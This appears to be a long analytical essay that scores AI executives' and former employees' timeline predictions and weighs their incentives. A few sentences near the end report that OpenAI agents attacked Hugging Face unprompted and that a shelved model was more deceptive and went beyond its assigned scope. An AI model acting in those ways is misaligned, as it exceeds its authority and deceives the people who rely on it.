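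Former employees have new interests in place of their old ones, and Aschenbrenner's are the largest. Kokotajlo runs a nonprofit that became famous for a scenario with 2027 in its title, and Brundage leads one that promotes independent audits of AI companies. Both men benefit from urgency about AI. Kokotajlo nevertheless moved his median forecast to the end of 2029 and then to the end of 2030 in the nine months after the scenario came out, which is a good reason to believe he reports what he thinks.

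Former employees' knowledge also goes out of date. Kokotajlo has had no ordinary access to OpenAI's unreleased models since April 2024, and his forecasts now rely on METR's measurements, surveys of other companies' staff and conversations with people still inside. Coxon's knowledge was current when he told the council that, by the end of his time at Anthropic, he was working to "automate" himself and that AI was nearly capable of it. This is closer to evidence about timelines than anything in his resignation posts, though he was describing his own job and not all of AI research.

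The hardest problem is that the former employees who speak publicly may not be representative. Employees who think AGI is 20 years away have little reason to resign in public over it, and nobody has asked everyone who left when they expect it. Leaving doesn't by itself produce short timelines, since Sutskever and Karpathy both left OpenAI and gave long ones. Many of those who resign with a warning give no date. Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June 2026 over a contract with the Pentagon, told the council there was roughly a one in three chance of an AI takeover, a view compatible with expecting AGI in 2028 or in 2045.

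In its April update, the AI Futures Project noted that some current AI company researchers it respects expect automated AI research even sooner than it does, and that they had been "doubling down" in private as well as in public. It gave this only a little weight because many other researchers disagree. But it said that if nobody at the companies expected automated coding by 2029, that would be a pretty good reason to doubt it would happen, so the fact that some do must be at least some evidence for it.

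Kokotajlo's median for AGI, about the first half of 2029, is close to Amodei's and falls inside Hassabis's latest window. Since Kokotajlo has no investors to please, this is some evidence that executives don't choose their dates to please theirs. It would be stronger evidence if he had worked out his date separately, but when former employees and their old companies agree on a date, they are often relying on the same data. Kokotajlo started from surveys of Anthropic's own staff, and he lengthened his estimate of the doubling time for coding uplift partly in deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt.

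## Near-term predictions that can now be scored

Most of the AGI dates that executives and former employees have given fall in 2027 or later, so nobody can check them yet. But the same people also made smaller predictions about 2025 and 2026, most of which have come due. The ones due in 2025 were mostly wrong, though some came true within about a year. The ones due in 2026 have mostly been right, and one was far too cautious.

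### How to score a prediction

Scoring takes four steps:

1. Fix the wording. Find the original sentence and keep its hedges.
2. Choose the reading before looking at the result. If a word like "code" or "agent" could mean several things, decide which one counts.
3. Set the date. When a speaker gives a range, such as 12 to 18 months, the deadline is the later end.
4. Record a hit, a miss or "not scorable". Claims that something "may" happen belong in the last group, because no outcome could contradict them.

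Anyone scoring these predictions in December 2026 already knows how they turned out, so they can no longer choose an interpretation without knowing the outcome. The next best approach is to score every reasonable interpretation and report all the results.

If the forecaster gave a probability, the standard measure is the Brier score:

$$\text{Brier score} = (p - \text{outcome})^2$$

Here $p$ is the probability, and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a wrong forecast made with complete certainty scores 1, and a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whatever happens.

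*2025 in AI predictions* includes a 2024 forecast by the AI developer Aidan McLau, who gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, so the forecast scores (0.6 − 0)², or 0.36. An AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 and another proved the Riemann hypothesis that November, but the score stays the same because both came after the forecast's deadline.

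Benjamin Todd gave a 7% chance to anything like this happening by the end of 2027, which sounded much more sensible at the time than McLau's prediction. Because it did happen, Todd's forecast gets a Brier score of (0.07 − 1)², or 0.86, where lower is better. That is more than twice the score of McLau, who was wrong about the year.

A single score doesn't show much about a forecaster. Someone who always says 60% and is right 60% of the time will average a Brier score of 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%, so it takes many forecasts to tell the two apart. Executives rarely give probabilities, so their predictions can usually be scored only as right or wrong.

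### Amodei on 90% of code

In a March 2025 interview, Dario Amodei said of a world where AI writes 90% of the code, "I think we'll be there in three to six months." He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI wrote essentially all of it, though he said programmers would still have to decide what to build and how to design it.

The deadline for 90% was therefore September 2025. Anthropic says that before it released its Claude Code tool in February 2025, Claude wrote only a low single-digit percentage of the code that the company merged into its shared codebase.

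Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. If he meant all the code in the world, he was plainly wrong, because even Anthropic, which makes one of the leading coding tools and has every reason to use it, hadn't reached 90%.

The more generous reading is that Amodei meant Anthropic's own code, and he later defended the prediction partly on that basis. In September 2025 he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the company's code. Only the top of that range would meet his prediction. About a month later he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei said it was true on many teams but "not uniformly".

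In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt investigated the claim using private conversations with Anthropic employees and Amodei's public statements. He concluded that AI wrote around 90% of merged lines on a minority of teams, but about 50% across the company. The share was probably closer to 90% if one counted all code that was at all useful, including single-use scripts. But people don't usually count such scripts when they talk about how much code an engineer has written, so he judged that the prediction had failed.

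Greenblatt also estimated how badly Amodei's prediction had failed. If "three to six months" means a median of four and a half, Amodei was giving about a 65% chance that it would come true within six months, for a Brier score of 0.42. Greenblatt expected Anthropic to need 9 to 15 months instead (December 2025 to June 2026).

It probably took longer than that. Claude wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code in May 2026. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of code contributions in September, according to the company's updated prospectus for its stock market listing. If both figures were calculated in the same way, Anthropic passed 90% between 14 and 18 months after the prediction, which is 8 to 12 months late. That is still a very fast rise from a few percent, and few people outside the company expected it.

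The prospectus deserves more trust than remarks in interviews, since investors can sue over false statements in it. Informal claims have tended to be higher than the official counts. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, said that AI was writing close to 100% of the code across Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*). Four months later the official figure was "more than 80%". Headlines also tend to overstate the figure. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* gives the share of code going into production as more than 80%.

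The twelve-month prediction can't strictly be scored, because Amodei said "may". If he had said "will", it would have been wrong for the company, where the share was above 80% two months after the deadline. The prediction came true early for Cherny, who wrote in December 2025 that Claude had produced every line of the 259 changes he had landed in the previous thirty days (quoted in Willison, 2025).

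### Lines of code and useful work

A third way to read Amodei's prediction is that AI would do 90% of the useful work in programming. *2025 in AI predictions* uses this reading and marks the prediction "false in the relevant sense" because the number of lines of code isn't a relevant measure.

Code takes so little effort to produce with AI that people ask for a lot of code they wouldn't otherwise have written. This raises AI's share of lines of code much faster than it raises what the company gets done. Greenblatt guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code.

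A rough calculation shows how large the gap is. Suppose engineers keep doing as much useful work as before, and AI's contribution multiplies the total by $u$. AI's share of the useful work is then

$$1 - \frac{1}{u}$$

If AI doubles output, it is doing 50% of the useful work. Its share is 75% at four times the output and 90% at ten times. AI was therefore probably doing less than half of the useful work at Anthropic in September 2025. In March 2026 the company polled 130 employees on its research teams, and the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thought the real figure was somewhat lower, so AI's share was at most about 75%.

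By October 2026 Anthropic's staff were informally reporting a speedup of about 12 times, which would make the share 92%. If their guess is right, Amodei's prediction came true on this reading too, roughly a year late. But the formula becomes less meaningful as people stop writing code and start directing AI to write it, because it is then hard to divide the credit between them.

Counting lines of code would give a far higher number. Anthropic reported an eightfold rise in code per engineer for the second quarter of 2026, but called it "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. According to Europa Press, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code in the third quarter as in 2024, though nobody at the company has claimed an equal rise in productivity.

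One of Anthropic's examples shows why the useful share is hard to determine. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made a class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same, but no company would have paid someone to spend that long on it. One could count the fixes as four years of work or as whatever the company would have been willing to pay for them.

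In September 2026 Anthropic published another measure, saying that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Claude wrote over 90% of the code that same month.

Greenblatt was more bothered by Amodei's failure to admit the miss than by the miss itself, and he worried that Anthropic would be just as slow to admit a miss on its forecast of powerful AI by early 2027. He also praised Amodei for making a prediction specific enough to be proved wrong. It is one of the few predictions by a chief executive that outsiders can score in this much detail.

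### Agents, engineers and working days

Sam Altman's January 2025 statement that the first AI agents "may" join the workforce that year isn't scorable either. Without the "may", its accuracy would depend on what joining the workforce means. Altman would have been right about programming but wrong about the workforce as a whole. Programming agents did a great deal of paid work in 2025, as Anthropic's rise to about 50% shows. But no agent existed that a manager could hire like an employee, and in October Andrej Karpathy was still saying that agents didn't work.

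In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta and its rivals would probably have AI that year that could do the work of a mid-level engineer. They did not have it by the end of the year. The best model then had a time horizon of about five hours, meaning that it failed about half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long. A mid-level engineer is expected to complete such tasks much more reliably.

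He also predicted, in April 2025, that within 12 to 18 months AI would write most of the code for certain internal Meta projects, including coding agents, and he specified that he didn't mean autocomplete. That deadline passed in October 2026, and only Meta's own count could settle whether he was right. He probably was, since "most" requires only a little over 50%, and Anthropic had reached that level a year earlier. Meta would have missed it only if it had been very slow to adopt the same kind of tools.

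Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that models would be able to work on their own for full eight-hour days by mid-2026. Measured by METR's time horizon, this came true months early, because Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours by early March 2026. METR then found that Opus 4.6's successor, Claude Mythos Preview, had a horizon of at least 16 hours, close to the most METR could measure with its existing tasks.

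Those horizons are for a 50% success rate. Greenblatt's projections paired a 16-hour horizon at 50% with only three hours at 80%, so Schrittwieser was wrong if working a full day means usually getting the work done. His words could also mean just that a model keeps running for eight hours, but that would be a trivial prediction. Eight hours on METR's scale is also less than a day's work for an experienced employee. The human times in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* are for people new to a project, such as a new hire or a freelancer, and someone who already knew the code would finish faster.

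Elon Musk's forecast that AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025 was clearly wrong. By any reasonable standard, a model that failed half of its five-hour tasks was not smarter than every person alive. "Probably" means a probability above 50%, so his Brier score for this forecast is worse than 0.25.

Miles Brundage warned that AI capabilities that could cause a very serious incident, with billions of dollars in damage or hundreds of deaths, seemed likely to arrive in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* rates this "likely false" because it found no strong sign of them. But Brundage was predicting a capability, which can exist for some time before anyone uses it. In the spring of 2026, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious weaknesses in important software within a few weeks, so he may have been only a few months early.

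### Research interns and small discoveries

In October 2025, OpenAI set a goal for September 2026, which eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* describes as having an intern-level research assistant. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the goal "according to our measurements". The company defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including ones that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

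This prediction came true by OpenAI's definition, but OpenAI gave that definition in the same post that declared success. Gear Live (2026) pointed out that the intern still needed a lot of supervision, since more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention.

By then, agents in OpenAI's research organization ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labor. This measures running time, not output, so it doesn't mean they did the work of three researchers. A better sign of their usefulness is that fewer people came to the office hours that teams held to help researchers fix broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

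EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's published success rates for October, which exclude any task where a person had to step in.

| Work | Earlier success rate without help | Latest success rate without help |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take a person two to four hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Tasks that take a person four to eight hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
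| Watching training runs for problems | not given | 79% (August to October) |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | not given | 25% (August to October) |

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the increases don't measure capability alone. The true improvement was larger than measured if researchers assigned harder work as they came to trust the agents, and smaller if they learned to avoid tasks the agents do badly.

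These tasks all take less than a day, while the definition includes tasks of a few days. The success rate drops by about a quarter between the two time ranges, which differ by a factor of two. If the same drop occurred with each further doubling, agents would finish about 20% of three-day tasks without help. Someone who expects an intern to complete most such tasks alone would call the prediction a miss. But human interns need help too, and a fair test would give them the same tasks. In a survey that asked a hypothetical question, the median OpenAI researcher would still have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the agents.

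OpenAI was much too cautious in its predictions about AI discoveries. In *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025), the company expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026. It was "pretty confident" of more significant ones "in 2028 and beyond", though it said it could be wrong.

Ten months later its own AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Taken literally, the forecast for 2026 was still correct, because an AI that can solve that problem can also make a very small discovery. But the forecast implied that large discoveries were at least two years away, and the first came about 16 months before the start of 2028. Altman's looser forecast from June 2025, that systems able to figure out novel insights would "likely" arrive in 2026, was more accurate.

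When OpenAI made this forecast, it knew more than anyone else about its unreleased models and had strong commercial reasons to promise more. It still underestimated what they would do within a year in mathematics, one of its strongest fields. This suggests that companies don't always exaggerate.

### The verdicts

| Prediction | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Legg: an impressive "proto-AGI" | end of 2019 | miss |
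| Musk: AI vastly smarter than humans | July 2025 | miss |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of all code | September 2025 | miss |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of Anthropic's code | September 2025 | miss, by 8 to 12 months |
| Amodei: AI does 90% of useful programming work | September 2025 | miss, perhaps by a year |
| Altman: agents "may" join the workforce | end of 2025 | not scorable |
| Musk: AI smarter than any single human | end of 2025 | miss |
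| Zuckerberg: AI does a mid-level engineer's work | end of 2025 | miss |
| Brundage: AI capable of causing a very serious incident | end of 2025 | probably a miss, by months |
| Amodei: AI "may" write essentially all code | March 2026 | not scorable |
| Schrittwieser: models work alone for full days | mid-2026 | hit at 50% success, miss at 80% |
| OpenAI: an automated research intern | September 2026 | hit, by its own definition |
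| Zuckerberg: AI writes most code for certain Meta projects | October 2026 | probably a hit |
| OpenAI: "very small discoveries" | end of 2026 | hit, but far too cautious |
| Altman: systems that figure out novel insights | end of 2026 | hit |

The difference between the two years has at least two causes. Progress sped up, with time horizons doubling about every four months, down from seven. The predictions for 2026 were also easier to meet, since OpenAI wrote and graded its own test for the intern, and "very small" is a low standard. Only Musk's forecasts wouldn't have been helped much by an extra year, since no model at the end of 2026 is clearly smarter than every person either.

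### Why one hit in five means little

Public scorecards usually reduce such a record to one number. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had logged 12 forecasts by August 2026 and settled five, one as a hit and four as misses. Three of the misses were Amodei's prediction about code, Musk's for 2025 and Altman's about agents. A reader could easily conclude that people who make predictions about AI are wrong 80% of the time.

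The Ledger describes its method as logging "the loudest public predictions about AI". Extreme predictions get more attention and are more likely to fail. A forecast that next year's models will be somewhat better would have come true every year, but such forecasts don't get repeated. *2025 in AI predictions* found that the forecasts it collected for 2025 also mostly overestimated AI. It warned of a similar bias, because people who expect impressive progress soon are the most likely to make notable predictions about it.

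Scoring AGI forecasts before AGI arrives adds another bias, because every forecast that has expired must be a miss. Forecasts with later dates remain "pending", which is how the Ledger lists those of both Demis Hassabis and Yann LeCun. A tally of AGI dates would therefore show no hits until AGI arrived, even if half of the forecasters turned out to be right.

Five cases are also so few that, even if they were a random sample, one correct prediction would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 70%.

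The fourth prediction that the Ledger counts as wrong came from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years. The Ledger cites the 17.3% growth in the number of American radiologists between 2014 and 2023. That growth refutes his advice about training, but his forecast was about how well the software would read scans, which a count of radiologists doesn't measure. The one correct prediction, that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of the AI companies. The Ledger's settled cases therefore include only three predictions by company leaders, one of which was hedged with "may".

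Other forecasters get much better results by choosing different questions. The State of AI Report, an annual review, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next 12 months and grades them a year later. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses, a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partial ones. Most of the misses were too early rather than misguided. In 2023, for example, it predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year, but this happened later.

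Its forecasters pick the questions and grade their own answers, so neither 48% nor 20% measures how predictable AI is. They admit that anyone could score well by predicting that nothing unusual will happen. A fair comparison requires asking different people the same questions, and Todd came close to this with experts and superforecasters.

To compile a fair record of the executives' predictions, someone would first have to choose the people and the period, then include every dated prediction they made, however unremarkable. Nobody seems to have done this for the leaders of the main AI companies.

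### How forecasts move

A forecast that hasn't expired can still be judged by what happens to its date as time passes. A simple measure is

$$\text{movement} = \frac{\text{change in the predicted date}}{\text{time between the two statements}}$$

The movement is 0 if the predicted date stays fixed and 1 if the event is always the same number of years away. A negative number means the predicted date is getting earlier. For forecasts that give a range, the figures below use the midpoint.

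| Forecaster | Statements compared | Change in date | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | December 2009 and December 2025 | none | 0 |
| Musk, AI smarter than all humans combined | April 2024 and January 2026 | 21 months later | 1 |
| Musk, AI smarter than any one human | April 2024 and August 2026 | 24 months later | about 0.9 |
| Hassabis | December 2025 and October 2026 | 50 months earlier | −5 |
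| Hassabis | January 2025 and October 2026 | 3 months later | 0.1 |
| Kokotajlo | April 2025 and January 2026 | about 30 months later | about 3 |
| Kokotajlo | January 2026 and April 2026 | about 18 months earlier | about −6 |

The result depends heavily on which statements one compares, and a selective choice of dates could make any of these leaders look foolish or steady. Hassabis appears to be bringing his date forward quickly if the count starts in December 2025, but his date has barely moved if it starts in January of that year. Musk's movement is close to 1 only from 2024 onwards. Between May 2022 and March 2024, he moved his date for AI at roughly human level or above from 2029 to 2025, a movement of about −2.

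A forecaster who never changes a predicted date can still be wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his date later and then earlier again within about a year, yet he has one of the better records. He publishes his reasons and changes his mind when the evidence changes.

Legg's movement of 0 reflects a change in his forecast, even though his date stayed the same. Each year without AGI should push a forecaster's date later unless good news offsets it. If Legg had kept his 2011 curve and only removed the years that passed without AGI, his median would have moved from about the start of 2027 to early 2031, a movement of 0.3.

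Musk's movement of 1 is harder to defend because he argues from exponential growth in computing. By that argument, the five years he gave in 2024 should have shrunk to about three by January 2026.

### Due by the end of December

Several more predictions expire on December 31, 2026, which leaves just enough time to choose a reading before the result is in.

Musk forecast that digital superintelligence, meaning an AI smarter than any human at anything, will arrive by the end of 2026 "for sure". The forecast fails if people can still reliably beat the best AI at even one ordinary intellectual task by then. Google's *Humanity's First Exam* found that the best models answer inconsistently, which suggests that such tasks are not hard to find. "For sure" means a probability of 1, so a miss would get the worst possible Brier score.

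Mustafa Suleyman predicted that AI would be able to act over "infinitely long time horizons" by the end of the year. This prediction can't be scored because no test could last long enough.

Altman's prediction that OpenAI will declare AGI achieved internally should count as a hit only if the company itself makes the declaration. Greg Brockman's personal belief that OpenAI has reached AGI doesn't meet that standard. An internal declaration could stay secret for a while, so if none is public by January 1, the prediction would be a provisional miss.

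The newest near-term claim has no deadline. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it "could imminently" reach the point its safety policy calls dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. It adds that the data arrive with a delay, so it might not recognize the acceleration until after it had happened.

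## What executives gain from short timelines

Investors, recruits and customers act on a forecast when they hear it, often years before anyone can check it. An executive who says AGI is near can therefore benefit even if the date turns out to be wrong. Listeners have good reason to discount such claims, but how much depends on the strength of the incentives and on what executives do when acting on their stated beliefs would be against their interests.

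### Five incentives

Raising money is the most obvious incentive. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion of it, but the company has promised to spend several times as much on computing. As it prepared to list its shares, it was boasting of a $30 trillion "total addressable market", according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). This term means the revenue a company would earn if it won every possible customer. If the figure is per year, it is about the size of the American economy. It is plausible only if AI can do a large share of all paid work, so an investor who accepts it also accepts much of Dario Amodei's forecast of powerful AI.

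According to VandeHei's summary of Kevin Roose's book, Sam Altman's fundraising depends on his ability to sell anyone on anything and his unshakable belief that scaling has no limit. If that belief is real, he is telling investors what he thinks. But many former colleagues complain that he tells different people different things, so his public forecasts are better evidence of his views than anything he says to one audience.

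Short timelines also help with hiring. Karpf notes that Anthropic's competitors can offer top engineers eight- or nine-figure pay. Someone who expects AGI in two years will want to work where it happens and will value the company's shares more highly. Warnings can attract recruits too. Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, according to The State of AI, and later told The Wall Street Journal that the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving. Hiring also limits exaggeration, since new employees soon see the unreleased models.

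Customers are a third audience. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, writes that AI's enormous risk and potential are in some ways Anthropic's main selling point, since the company courts businesses by stressing safety. A bank that expects AI to take over much of its office work has a reason to sign up early, and if it also expects AI to be dangerous, it has a reason to choose a careful supplier. But Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports from the company's filing that customers can cut their usage fairly quickly, so Anthropic still needs a good product to keep the customers a forecast helps it win.

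Critics are most suspicious of Anthropic over regulation. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei argued that Claude Mythos Preview's ability to find security flaws proved "beyond doubt" that AI models now mattered to national strategy. The closer the danger seems, the more lawmakers will rely on rules that somebody has already drafted. Karpf objects that Amodei wants the government to require the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, which would cost its rivals more. Reason's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* (2025) similarly argues that he favors regulation Anthropic can afford. In a dispute with Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Amodei vehemently denied trying to control the industry, according to Fortune (2025). Huang also has a stake, because a slower industry would buy fewer of Nvidia's chips.

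An executive who predicts AGI soon implies that his own company is close to building it. Quartz read Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* as partly a "positioning statement" and counted 12 uses of the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Elon Musk gains more from this than Amodei does, because xAI is behind by his own account, and saying that AGI "will be Grok 5" keeps people thinking of xAI as a contender.

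### The AGI clause

For several years, OpenAI also had a contractual reason to care about the word AGI. Microsoft began investing in the company in 2019 and received rights to use its technology, except AGI. If OpenAI's board declared that the company had built AGI, Microsoft would lose access to any technology it developed afterwards.

This gave OpenAI a reason to say that AGI was near, since even threatening to declare it would help in negotiations. Microsoft had a reason to doubt any such claim, and to ask for a definition that OpenAI couldn't meet just by holding a board vote.

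Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on a financial definition of AGI in 2023. The Information reported in December 2024 that under the agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems were capable of generating the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. WIRED later reported that the contract called this "sufficient AGI" and that Microsoft had to agree that OpenAI had reached it. The definition is easier to measure than most, but it measures profit rather than capability, so a very good advertising system might pass and an AI that made great discoveries nobody could charge for would fail. OpenAI was losing money at the time, so on this definition AGI was probably much further away than Altman's public forecasts implied.

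The clause may also have discouraged OpenAI from defining AGI more carefully. WIRED reported in June 2025 that the company had written but not published a research paper, *Five Levels of General AI Capabilities*. The paper set out a scale for grading AI systems, which outsiders could have used to check the company's claims. Some people involved worried that publishing the paper would make it harder to declare AGI later. OpenAI denied that it had held the paper back to protect its partnership with Microsoft.

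In October 2025, when OpenAI restructured itself as a more conventional for-profit company, the two sides rewrote the clause:

- An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI.
- Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.
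- Microsoft could pursue AGI on its own.

An AGI declaration was now worth much less to OpenAI, which could no longer put one into effect alone. If Greg Brockman was right that the term no longer triggered anything, a declaration was worth nothing under the contract by September 2026.

The contract was probably not the main reason OpenAI's leaders talked about AGI, because they kept doing so after the clause was gone, when Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". Altman's footnote about the contract in *Three Observations* suggests that the clause, if anything, made them more careful.

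### How far to discount a claim

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI will arrive by a certain date, and an executive then says that it will. If AGI really is coming by then, the executive would say "soon" 90% of the time. If it isn't, the executive would still say "soon" 60% of the time, whether from self-interest or honest optimism. By Bayes' rule, the listener's new estimate should be

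$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.27}{0.69} \approx 39\%$$

The executive's claim that AGI is coming soon should raise a reader's estimate of the chance that it is by nine percentage points. The increase is this small because the executive says "soon" only one and a half times as often when AGI is near as when it isn't.

Now suppose the same executive says "not soon". That would happen 10% of the time if AGI were coming by the date and 40% of the time if it weren't, so the estimate should fall to

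$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.1}{0.3 \times 0.1 + 0.7 \times 0.4} = \frac{0.03}{0.31} \approx 10\%$$

Hearing "not soon" lowers the listener's estimate by 20 points, more than twice as much as hearing "soon" raised it. An executive with a lot to gain from a short timeline would rarely give a long one by mistake. The 10% in this example may even be too high. If the executive would say "not soon" only 2% of the time when AGI was coming, the listener's estimate should drop to about 2%.

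| Speaker | Says "soon" when it is true | Says "soon" when it is false | 30% becomes, after "soon" | 30% becomes, after "not soon" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, no stake | 90% | 10% | 79% | 5% |
| Biased | 90% | 60% | 39% | 10% |
| Biased, and almost never too cautious | 98% | 60% | 41% | 2% |
| Says "soon" whatever happens | 100% | 100% | 30% | never says it |

Altman had little to gain from denying in January 2025 that OpenAI had built AGI, so his denial was more credible than his claim two weeks earlier to know how to build it. Such "not soon" statements can still be unreliable. Demis Hassabis lengthened his forecast in December 2025, probably against Google's interest, then shortened it again within ten months.

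Hearing the same claim from several executives adds less evidence than it seems to. If three biased speakers were independent, a listener who began with a 30% estimate that AGI is coming soon would raise it to 59% after all three said "soon". But the leaders of AI companies look at similar evidence and have similar incentives, so the right figure is between the 39% justified by one speaker and 59%, probably nearer the lower end.

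The 60% figure is invented, and no published study appears to have estimated the real one for AI executives. The closest research is *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), in which Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 predictions of human-level AI. Experts' dates looked much like other people's, with a strong tendency to put AI 15 to 25 years ahead, whereas today's executives mostly give dates within five years. The paper did not test whether forecasters with money at stake gave earlier dates.

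Finance researchers have shown how one could measure the bias. In 1999 Roni Michaely and Kent Womack compared stock analysts whose banks had just taken a company public with analysts whose banks had not. The first group's recommended stocks did worse. A similar study of AI would ask the same questions of executives and of equally well-informed people with no stake. Such people are hard to find, because almost everyone who has seen the unreleased models works for the companies or used to.

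### Evidence that executives mean it

Shane Legg had no company to promote when he made his 2009 forecast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) points out that he was working on AI's risks by 2016, long before he co-founded Anthropic. That is good evidence that his concern is real, but it doesn't support his dates. The paper he co-wrote in 2016 was about practical problems, such as how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking things over.

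Altman's record is less favorable to him because his forecasts became much shorter as OpenAI raised money. In 2015, before he had an AI company, he thought superhuman AI was probably decades away. But AI also improved a great deal in those years. The AI researchers in Katja Grace's surveys, most of whom had no company to promote, moved their own 50% date 14 years earlier between 2016 and 2023. Progress in AI can therefore explain some of Altman's change, though his dates moved further than theirs.

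Private messages are another way to check whether executives believe their public claims, and Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has made some of them public. In May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". This fits the essay he published that year, but he was also trying to interest Musk in the project that became OpenAI, which makes the email weaker evidence of what he believed. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever wrote to his co-founders that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. OpenAI's public image was then built on openness, so the founders' private and public statements differed on that point, though they agreed that AI was coming. Neither email gives a date, so neither can confirm a forecast for 2026 or 2028.

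Sacrifices by executives are harder to fake. On September 13, 2026, Amodei told CBS News, "We need to slow down" (*"For too long the industry lied" about AI risks*, CBS News, 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published the day before, gave two reasons: AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the danger.

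Amodei's call for a slowdown committed Anthropic to only one immediate step, giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. The limits he proposed on the pace of progress would require other companies, and eventually other countries, to join in. Slowing down alone would hurt Anthropic's business, but he argued that a coordinated slowdown need not sacrifice commercial advantage. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but says his concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it down, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the stock listing. Anthropic filed for the listing six weeks after the proposal.

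Altman, by contrast, said that week that a stock listing for OpenAI would be "ill-timed" given the safety concerns and would not happen until 2027 (Shontell, 2026, *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*). He also said he would have no problem standing up to investors if he had to pause development. Delaying a listing has a cost, though companies often do it for ordinary business reasons.

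OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence, because the company did not wait for its rivals to do the same. It had planned an October release, but confirmed in late September that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*). Jackson (2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*) writes that the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do. Jackson gives OpenAI a fair bit of credit but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to decide.

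Shelving the model set OpenAI back only modestly, because it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to shelve it, since businesses don't want agents that deceive them. The decision shows that OpenAI takes misbehavior in its existing models seriously, but it is only weak evidence of when its leaders expect AGI.

Anthropic has made a larger sacrifice for a different principle. It refused to give the American government permission to use its models for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon later designated the company a national security risk. The dispute shows that Anthropic will give up business for its beliefs, but its beliefs about surveillance don't depend on when powerful AI arrives.

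### Whether warnings are advertising

A skeptic can argue that warnings about AI's dangers are good for business, because a product that might take over the internet sounds powerful. The State of AI calls existential risk "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss", because discussing it sets the company apart as the careful one.

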